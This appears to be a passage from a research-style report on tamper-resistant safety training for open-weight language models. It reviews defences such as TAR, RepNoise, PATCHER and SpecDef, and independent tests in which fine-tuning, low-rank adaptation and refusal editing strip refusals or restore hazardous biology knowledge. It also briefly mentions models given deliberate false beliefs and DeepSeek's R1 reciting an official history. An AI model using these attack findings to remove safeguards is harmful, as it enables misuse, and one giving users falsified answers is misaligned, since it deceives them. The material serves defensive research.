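The products also make small models look more capable than they are, because guessing alone would score 25 per cent on four-option questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge questions are harmless in themselves, and that a model may be worse at the dangerous open-ended tasks the questions stand in for.

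Larger models were not noticeably harder to strip of their constraints. None needed more than 24 training steps on the harmful examples, although each step takes more computation on a larger model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Most of these experiments stopped once the model complied. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

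In biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, then gave it four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered copy beat the human expert baseline, but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On one test it scored one point higher than a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and on the rest it scored lower. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered copy performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

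OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered copy of gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology. But without the extra training and the browser, at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. OpenAI did not give the other models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates what they could do and probably exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added.

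OpenAI's cybersecurity training, which used 264 practice hacking challenges, raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Every model tested, including o3, failed all five simulated networks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing its refusals could not help. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

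OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered copy stayed below the company's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the study, the added risk was small, but a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

This conclusion applies to August 2025. Even then, o3 was not OpenAI's most worrying model, because the company had already treated a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have since released successors to the open models in the comparison. GLM-5.3 clearly outperforms the compared open models in cybersecurity, judging by its results in tests by Irregular and Anthropic, although those tests differed from OpenAI's.

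### Removing a refusal and teaching a skill

OpenAI's study is useful partly because it separates how hard it is to make a model willing from how hard it is to make it able. A short extra round of reinforcement learning removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Making it a better hacker was much harder. OpenAI tried reinforcement learning, training on successful solutions, and letting the model choose among several attempts, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. Most of the gain in biology came from dropping refusals and adding the browser. Similarly, the 51 harmful examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used made the largest Llama compliant but did not change its biology score.

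It is possible to teach a model a skill after pre-training with the right resources. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills this way, but few attackers could match the computing power, staff and training tasks it had as a developer. OpenAI also points out that gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of this kind, so there may have been less left to gain.

Durability refers only to the cost of making a model willing to comply with harmful requests. GLM-5.3 already had the hacking skills, so an attacker had almost no other costs. Stripping the refusals from a 1-billion-parameter Llama costs far less, but the resulting model knows much less about biology, and an attacker would do better to download a larger model than to try to teach the small one.

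## Training methods designed to resist tampering, and their authors' results

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals because ordinary safety training leaves its weights very close to those of a model that would comply. Since 2022, researchers have tried to train models so that the same attack takes much longer, fails, or leaves the attacker with a useless model. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as a safeguard whose removal takes an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

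An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences on this basis. Twelve, which the paper calls anchoring, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, which it calls self-destruction, let the model learn harmful behaviour but damage its general ability in the process.

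Most of these defences interfere with the attacker's training. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful replies lowers the loss on those replies, so the defender wants weights from which that loss falls slowly, or falls only if the model gets worse at everything else.

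### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a harmful task but still good at the wanted ones. They adapted a technique from meta-learning but reversed its usual goal, which is to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. They repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, then changed the starting weights so that the attacker's loss would end up higher.

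"Self-Destructing Models" reports a small experiment on a model that classifies text instead of writing it. The method made the model hard to adapt to identifying people's gender but preserved its ability to classify their professions. Despite the paper's title, Zloczower and colleagues count the method as an anchoring defence, because it blocks one task and isn't designed to wreck the rest of the model. Its main influence was the use of a simulated attacker during training, which many later defences copied.

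### Representation noising

Rosati et al. (2024), in *Representation Noising*, observed that safety training displaces a model's harmful capabilities without replacing them. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the harmful information from the model's activations. Its training objective has three parts, which make the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserve its performance on harmless tasks, and push the activations produced by harmful text towards random noise (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 2026). If a dangerous recipe and gibberish produce similar activations, fine-tuning has little useful structure to build on.

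Rosati et al. found that the defence works to the extent that it removes harmful information from all layers of the network, which they call its depth. This fits the evidence that ordinary refusals are shallow, although "shallow" there referred to the opening words of a reply rather than to layers.

RepNoise realistically assumes that the developer has no control over the model after release. However, *Representation Noising* claims protection only against "in-distribution" attacks, which use the same kind of harmful examples as the defence, and a real attacker can choose others. The researchers also report areas in which the method remained ineffective.

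### How TAR works

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the best-known defence of this type. Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, posted in 2024 and published at a conference in 2025. They applied it separately to safeguards that restrict hazardous knowledge and to safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

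The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering. For refusals, this can be standard safety training. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a method they call random mapping. It assigns each fragment of text a fixed random list of numbers, then trains the model to produce activations resembling those lists when it processes hazardous text. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves the model's other abilities.

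In the second phase, the developer looks for weights that minimise a weighted sum:

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> × E[ *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*); *D*<sub>TR</sub>) ] + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*; *D*<sub>retain</sub>)

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them.
- E is the average over simulated attacks, drawn at random from a prepared set.
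- *D*<sub>TR</sub> is a set of hazardous examples that the simulated attacker did not train on, and *L*<sub>TR</sub> is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the attack has succeeded.
- *D*<sub>retain</sub> is a set of harmless text. *L*<sub>retain</sub> adds the model's ordinary prediction loss on that text to a penalty for letting its activations drift from their values before this phase.
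- *λ*<sub>TR</sub> and *λ*<sub>retain</sub> are fixed numbers that set how much each goal counts.

The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> turned out to be crucial. The obvious choice is the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, as in the self-destructing models. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up for the first few steps, but at later steps the loss was low again. They had more success with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next fragments:

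*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of fragment *i*. Entropy is highest when every fragment is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 fragments, so its maximum entropy is log(128,256), or about 11.76. If entropy on hazardous text is still close to this after an attack, the model can only guess at that text. For refusals, the researchers used a loss that is low when the attacked model still rates a refusal as more probable than the harmful reply.

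In each training step, the algorithm copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At several points during this fine-tuning, it calculates the tamper-resistance loss on held-out hazardous text and the gradient of that loss. These points serve as attacks of different lengths, so the algorithm doesn't have to run a separate attack for each length. It then discards the copy, calculates the gradient of *L*<sub>retain</sub> at the original weights, adds the two gradients, weighted by their *λ* values, and moves the original weights a small step in the direction opposite the sum. Applying a gradient from the attacked copy to the original weights is an approximation, but tracing the exact effect of each weight through 64 steps of attack would take far too much computation.

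The *λ* values multiply the two gradients before the algorithm adds them. In an invented example, a single weight has a tamper-resistance gradient of −0.5 and a retain gradient of +1.2. With both *λ* values at 1, the sum is +0.7, so the algorithm lowers the weight, which favours ordinary ability. With *λ*<sub>TR</sub> at 4, the sum is 4 × (−0.5) + 1.2 = −0.8, so it raises the weight, which favours resistance. The researchers set *λ*<sub>TR</sub> to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry. In biology, raising it from 1 to 4 cut the average score on hazardous questions after an attack from 39.9 to 35.2 per cent, but also cut the general knowledge score from 62.5 to 54.7 per cent.

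To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers repeated the training step 750 times on eight high-end processors. Each repetition simulated 64 attack steps, for a total of 48,000 for one subject. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing.

### TAR's results

The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The published version reports 26 attacks aimed at restoring the model's knowledge of biology, 24 for chemistry and 24 for cybersecurity. Each attack fine-tuned the model for 500 steps, but the training material, learning rate and other settings varied. The scores below come from four-option questions, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

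| Subject | General knowledge, without → with TAR | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | Best of four other methods, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

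TAR clearly outperformed the other methods, whose protection mostly disappeared. But its average result in biology obscures some large failures. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model scoring 30 per cent or below, close to guessing. The other eight brought its score to between 43 and 68 per cent, and the most successful one nearly restored the undefended model's 70.5 per cent. Durability is the least effort needed to remove a constraint, so one low-effort attack that works matters more than 18 that fail. By this standard TAR did better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the most successful attacks brought the model's score to only 38 and 36 per cent.

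The two most successful biology attacks used low-rank adaptation, the same inexpensive technique that Lermen and colleagues had used on Llama 2 in 2023. TAR's simulated attackers had always changed all of the weights. An earlier version of TAR had also failed against an attack it was not trained to resist, which mixed harmless and hazardous material and brought the biology score to 58.7 per cent. After the researchers added a short version of that attack to the simulated ones, the score was 29.7 per cent. They reasonably take this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses one at a time, but the patches have to come before release.

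Ordinary ability fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. As a share of the original score, the loss was 11 per cent in cybersecurity, 17 per cent in chemistry and 19 per cent in biology. Hossain and colleagues set a limit of 10 per cent on the loss a successful attack can cause, so they would not have counted an attack that did this much damage as a success. Much of the loss in biology came from the initial safeguard, which alone lowered general knowledge to 59.7 per cent.

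As with the self-destruction defences, attacks on TAR that failed to restore hazardous knowledge usually left the model's general knowledge low as well. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that it could also hurt innocent users whose training data happens to include restricted material. Harmless fine-tuning without such material is still possible. Training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent.

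The results for refusals were much weaker. Before any attack, the TAR model was worse at refusing than the ordinary Llama 3, complying with 31.4 per cent of harmful requests compared with 14.7 per cent. Its conversation score was also lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. After five attacks with harmful conversations, it was only slightly better at refusing than the ordinary model, complying with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests on average compared with 72.5 per cent. TAR's reputation therefore rests on its results for knowledge, not for ordinary refusals like those people removed from GLM-5.3.

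### Why "thousands" of steps became "hundreds"

The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* originally said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the published abstract says hundreds of steps. The earlier version described 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000.

The change followed a test by outside researchers, who found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. A defense should not depend much on this order, because an attacker can shuffle the examples. In the published version, Tamirisa and colleagues trace the problem to a fault in a widely used software library. Their program specified a new random order for each test, but the library overrode this setting with a default. The test attacks therefore presented examples in orders already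 used in the model's defensive training.

After correcting the fault, the researchers found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps and variable beyond that, so they limited the main tests to 500 steps. The average biology score after attack rose from 31.3 to 35.2 per cent between the two versions, while the chemistry and cybersecurity scores fell slightly. They also found that their supposedly harmless training text contained a good deal of hazardous material, which had let people extract some of the restricted knowledge through prompts alone. They cleaned the text and retrained the models.

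The researchers published both mistakes, neither of which was obvious. The fault in the library made the attacks look weaker than they were without producing any visible error.

### Longer simulated attacks and generated ones

If longer simulated attacks give better protection, a developer will want to run them more cheaply. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, presents a method called PATCHER that reuses each attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, *δ*. The developer then trains the original model to give safe replies both as it is and with *δ* added:

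loss = *α* × *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(*θ*)

Here *L* is the prediction loss on safe replies, and *α*, which the researchers set at 0.5, sets the balance between the attacked and unattacked models. The researchers use each *δ* for 1,000 training steps, whereas TAR needs a separate 64-step attack for every step. Reusing *δ* weakens the defence, because *δ* becomes out of date as the model changes. With a fresh *δ* every 200 steps, the defended model later complied with 8.8 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 18.2 per cent with a fresh one every 1,000.

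That second figure comes from the main test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful replies and school mathematics, PATCHER's model complied with 18 to 27 per cent of the requests in three standard sets. A model with ordinary safety training complied with 39 to 59 per cent. PATCHER's model learned the mathematics about as well, so harmless fine-tuning still worked. It also resisted manipulative prompts better, although the researchers had not trained it against them.

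However, the attacks in these tests drew on the same collection of harmful examples as the simulated attacks, though not the same examples. When the attack used a different collection, compliance on one set of requests was 71.4 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for ordinary safety training. Larger sets of attack data also weakened the protection. PATCHER has largely solved the computing demands of longer simulated attacks, but it hasn't solved the problem of attacks the developer didn't simulate.

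AntiDote, a 2025 proposal, trains a second network to generate attacks while the model learns to resist them. The attacks are harmful changes to the model's weights, in the compact form used in low-rank adaptation, and the model learns to stay safe when they are applied. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the second network bases each change on the model's activations, so it can adjust its attacks as the defence improves. In principle this should uncover weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks would miss. But the attacks are all low-rank changes, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* points out that an attacker can instead retrain all the weights. TAR, by contrast, was trained only against simulated attackers that retrained all the weights, and low-rank adaptation then defeated it in biology.

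### Defences that degrade the model

The three self-destruction defences aim to make a model less useful if an attacker succeeds in making it harmful. Zloczower and colleagues describe a different mechanism for each. In CTRAP, the developer simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. In SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, such as a cake recipe in reply to a question about explosives. Removing this behaviour through further training is intended to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions as well.

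SEAM works on the gradients directly. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and *g*<sub>c</sub> the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of length *η* to lower the harmful loss, the loss on ordinary tasks becomes approximately

*L*<sub>c</sub>(*θ* − *η* *g*<sub>h</sub>) ≈ *L*<sub>c</sub>(*θ*) − *η* (*g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>)

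The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients point in opposite directions, which makes this sum negative, so a step raises the ordinary loss. With two weights and invented gradients of (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the sum is −6 + 1 = −5, so a step with *η* = 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by 0.05.

This formula describes a single step from the released weights, and the gradients change as the weights move. An attacker can also train on ordinary tasks at the same time and look for a path that lowers both losses, so the trap works only if every such path is long. The trap could also affect users who aren't attackers. For example, the hospital described earlier, which weakens its model's refusals by accident, would instead ruin its model by accident. That might be safer, because the staff would notice.

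### Slowing retraining by reshaping the weights

Another approach needs no simulated attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat tamper resistance as a question of convergence, or how many steps training takes to reach its goal. For a standard form of training, the number of steps that guarantees success grows in proportion to

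(*C* × *d* / *ε*)²

where *C* is the greatest curvature of the loss (how sharply its slope can change), *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and *ε* is how close the attacker needs to get. Increasing the distance is difficult because a pre-trained model is already close to good weights for almost any task. Curvature is easier to control. If it rises tenfold, the number of steps rises a hundredfold, because the attacker has to take much smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

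Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, raises curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef would replace it with two layers, one that multiplies by 20,000 and one that multiplies by 0.0001, so the output stays the same. But if fine-tuning changes the second number by 0.00001, the output changes by 10 per cent, whereas the same change to the original 2 would have changed it by 0.0005 per cent. An attacker who uses a normal learning rate turns the model's output into nonsense. With a much lower rate, the updates become too small to have any effect in the computer's arithmetic. In a real model, a layer is a grid of weights, and SpecDef enlarges the grid's strongest components, called its largest singular values.

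The researchers applied SpecDef to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from which they had already removed biology knowledge by another method. Without SpecDef, an attacker restored the knowledge in roughly 20 to 120 training steps. With five layers enlarged by a factor of 10,000, training broke down within about 15 steps at every learning rate they tried, and the biology score stayed at around 20 per cent. Three training algorithms that were more sophisticated also failed when the factor was high enough. The researchers needed a larger factor to reliably stop fine-tuning on harmful requests, and one million worked in every run. A factor of 10,000 was also enough for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

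SpecDef changed benchmark scores by no more than about one point, and reshaping ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. But it removes much of the benefit of open weights by making models hard to adapt or compress. The main drawback, which benchmarks of the released model don't measure, is that SpecDef in its present form slows all fine-tuning, harmless or not. A hospital could use a SpecDef model but could not train it on medical text. Compression also fails. Rosati and colleagues tried it as a possible attack and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. Most of the modified copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face were compressed, because people want models that fit on their own machines.

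Rosati and colleagues recommend defences like SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse. They do not present SpecDef as security against a determined attacker, and they prove that someone who understands this kind of defence can undo it.

### Proposals that protect something else

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) considers whether a developer can stop a released model from later acquiring a particular capability, even when the person training it uses clean data unrelated to the developer's own. Most earlier defences try to preserve behaviour the model already has, such as refusing. Blocking new capabilities would be useful for a model like GLM-5.2, which had few cyber refusals to protect but whose base Z.ai later developed into a model much better at hacking. It is also a harder goal, since the developer has to predict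 which skills will be dangerous.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) also aims to slow retraining. It focuses on plateaus where the loss is nearly flat, rather than on the condition number, which measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. TAR also produces such a plateau, which lasted 1,000 steps in one test.

Casper and colleagues mention proposals to give models specific false beliefs about hazardous procedures instead of removing the knowledge. An attacker who got past the refusals would then receive confidently worded instructions that don't work. DeepSeek's R1 does something similar when it recites an official history. Both have the drawback that an honest user can't tell which answers the developer has falsified.

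### Comparing the methods

Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet thoroughly compared all the main types of defence on the same benchmark, so the table gives the figures reported by each method's developers.

| Method | What it protects | Attack in the main tests | Model size | Cost to the developer | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, knowledge | Absence of hazardous knowledge | 500 steps of fine-tuning | 8 billion | 750 rounds of simulated attack on 8 processors | 7.5 to 12.6 points of general knowledge |
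| TAR, refusals | Refusal | Ten passes over 541 harmful conversations | 8 billion | 100 rounds | Conversation score falls from 8.1 to 6.3 |
| PATCHER | Refusal | 2,000 steps of fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training | Little effect on learning mathematics |
| SpecDef | Whatever the model already does | Fine-tuning at several learning rates | 8 and 20 billion | Seconds | About 1 point or less, but harmless fine-tuning also fails |

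The methods' training times are hard to compare directly, but PATCHER's developers also timed some of the other methods on the same small model. Ordinary safety training took one hour, TAR took 2.5 hours, and Booster, which simulates a single harmful step, took 3.32 hours. A version of PATCHER that runs the attack and the defence on separate processors took 1.55 hours. At this scale, the cost of computing would hardly discourage a developer, but losing a tenth or more of a model's general knowledge would, because developers compete on general-knowledge scores.

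In all the main tests, the attacker fine-tunes the model, but Anthropic used refusal editing on GLM-5.3. SpecDef probably doesn't protect against refusal editing, because it preserves the model's behaviour and so presumably also the activations that control refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fine-tuning and that testers should try other kinds of tampering.

The models are also small. The largest, gpt-oss-20b, is less than a thirtieth the size of GLM-5.3. Tamirisa and colleagues expect TAR's computing demands to be a problem for larger models.

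These tests involve dangerous knowledge, harmful requests and, for SpecDef, image models, but not political constraints. But the methods are not mathematically limited to safety. TAR's loss for refusals requires only pairs of preferred and unwanted replies, and a developer could use answers about Taiwan for those pairs. A method that made refusals hard to remove could make it equally hard for a company like Perplexity to remove a government's official position from a model.

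## Independent tests of tamper-resistant training

In an independent test of a defence, people other than its inventors choose which attacks to try. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, tested the defences RepNoise and TAR this way in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They picked these two because the inventors had stated clearly which attacks the defences were meant to withstand. The researchers attacked the models the inventors had published and kept mostly to the kinds of attack the inventors claimed to have covered.

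### Small changes that overturned results

The original RepNoise tests used the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so each attack had only one possible result. Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to shuffle the examples and run each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 model after the same attack.

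TAR did no better in independent tests. Its inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the hazardous biology score to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, close to that of Llama 3 without TAR. Five runs take only five times as much compute as one, and an attacker needs only one success, so the best run measures protection better than the average does.

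The researchers then replaced the defence developers' training programs with a widely used standard one. Attacks became more successful and more consistent, and RepNoise no longer gave any protection. Faults in the original RepNoise program may have hidden this weakness. The program trained the attacked model partly on the filler that pads short examples to a standard length, and 75.3 per cent of the test questions also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack.

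A small change to the training schedule made attacks on TAR succeed every time. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, in which case any attack that stays stable will get past it.

Even the format of the questions affected the results. An early version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on hazardous biology questions in the standard format, the same as guessing. It scored over 45 per cent when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, without changing the weights. TAR's inventors fixed this in a second version, but that version also responded badly to harmless biology questions.

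These results cast doubt on the idea that the defences remove harmful information. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely resumed answering harmful questions, though those examples could not have taught it how. TAR's model also recovered most of its biology score after training on supposedly harmless text. The evidence for TAR is weaker because its inventors reported finding hazardous material in that text, so the model may have relearned some of what it had lost.

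### TamperBench

TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, applies the same procedure to many models and defences. Its main experiment tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless material, six fine-tuned it on harmful material, and one changed its activations while it was running. Each pairing of model and attack was run with 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. For each pairing, TamperBench reports the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 per cent.

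The tests measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. An average of 0.74 could mean complete help with about three requests in four, or slightly flawed help with all of them. The score doesn't show whether the instructions would work. Without a limit on how much ability the model could lose, one attack maximised Qwen3-8B's harm score but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

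Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 after its most damaging attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A specialised form of harmful fine-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, only slightly more than the 0.81 for low-rank adaptation, a simpler method that takes little compute.

Five of the 21 models were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had already defended and published. TAR improved the worst-case score the most, lowering it from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended Llama. Guessing would score about 0.1, since most questions have ten options. Eight points of the 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

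This loss makes TAR's harm score hard to interpret. TamperBench sets its 10 per cent limit relative to the defended model's own score, so an attacked TAR model needed to score only about 0.16 to count as having kept its ability. Such a model might write a convincing reply to a harmful request, but it would be a poor assistant for any user, including a criminal. The test is also unfavourable to TAR in one respect, because it measures refusal, for which TAR's inventors had reported only small gains. Their main claim concerned hazardous knowledge.

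Another of the five, CRL, did help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended Llama. But malicious attacks raised both scores to 0.85.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the score without a defence. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and did not prevent most of the harm. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

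### When tuned defences helped

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, as they had tuned the attacks against the models. The table gives the best results.

| Defence and model | Harm after weaker attack, undefended | Harm after weaker attack, tuned defence |
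|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B before post-training | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B after post-training | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the damage to ability in five of six cases. The full-strength attack still brought every tuned model to at least 0.82.

The weaker attack resembles an accident, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on records that contain a few harmful passages. A defence like Booster could be worth using against such accidents, provided the developer doesn't advertise it as protection against someone trying to remove the model's refusals.

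### Longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues ran one kind of attack for many steps, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the attack. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372.

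The smallest increase in harm since release was only 0.022, so comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative than comparing them with their release versions. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harm scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The paper concludes that most of the defences delay harmful training rather than prevent it. Even that may overstate their effect, because in most runs harm rose over about the same stretch of training as it did without a defence.

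One attack on a Llama 2 model defended by a method called Vaccine raised its harm score from 0.013 to 0.393 and also increased its ability from 0.451 to 0.537.

The clearest exception was VAA, a method that emphasises the safety examples a model handles worst. On the Zephyr model, it kept the harm score at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and the defence did not hold as well on the other models. CTRAP, which is meant to make a model useless if an attack succeeds, did poorly on Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harm rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell by only 13 per cent.

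Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to each defence's limited assumptions about the attacker. A developer can train a model to keep refusing when its weights move a short distance, or after a simulated attack of a certain length. But further training after release eventually moves the weights past that limit, after which the model can learn harmful replies much as an undefended one does. Simulating longer attacks raises the limit, but an attacker can still train past it.

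### Measuring safety and ability throughout an attack

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also measured models throughout an attack, but combined the results into a single score. Every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, they multiplied the share of hazardous biology questions that the model got wrong by the model's average score on three general tests. They combined these products over the whole attack, so a model that stays safe for 400 steps scores better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

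TAR came last of eleven models. Its score is given as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. A Llama 3 model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. With only 100 questions per test, this difference could easily be due to chance.

TAR's result suggests a problem with the measurement. Its safety score of 0.917 implies that it answered only about 8 per cent of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so this score is weak evidence of how much knowledge it retained. The combined score also penalises any loss of ability during the attack, so a self-destruction defence would get a low score even if it worked as intended.

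### Attacks without retraining

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM are designed to resist fine-tuning, so refusal editing might bypass them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied refusal editing to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with and without two of these defences. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered before and after the edit.

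| Defence | BeaverTails requests | AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against refusal editing, which makes sense because its defense is triggered by gradient-based training, and refusal editing doesn't follow gradients. TAR gave more protection, though it wasn't designed for this kind of attack.

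The rates after editing are higher than an attacker would get from a single edited model, because Kuo and colleagues produced up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they selected one version in advance, SEAM answered 58 per cent of the BeaverTails requests and TAR answered only 6 per cent, which for TAR was barely more than before the edit. The HarmBench figure for TAR is unreliable, because another table in the paper gives 77 per cent for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models with simulated attacks of at most 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original, so the original might have done better or worse.

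*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destruction defence. All three gave substantially more harmful replies after tampering that left their weights unchanged. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

Developers can include refusal editing among the attacks they train against. Kuo and colleagues added this training to the existing defences and reduced the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 per cent, a modest gain against an attack they already knew about.

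### From thousands of steps to several hundred

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to the review, the best defences withstand only "around several hundred steps" of fine-tuning in independent tests.

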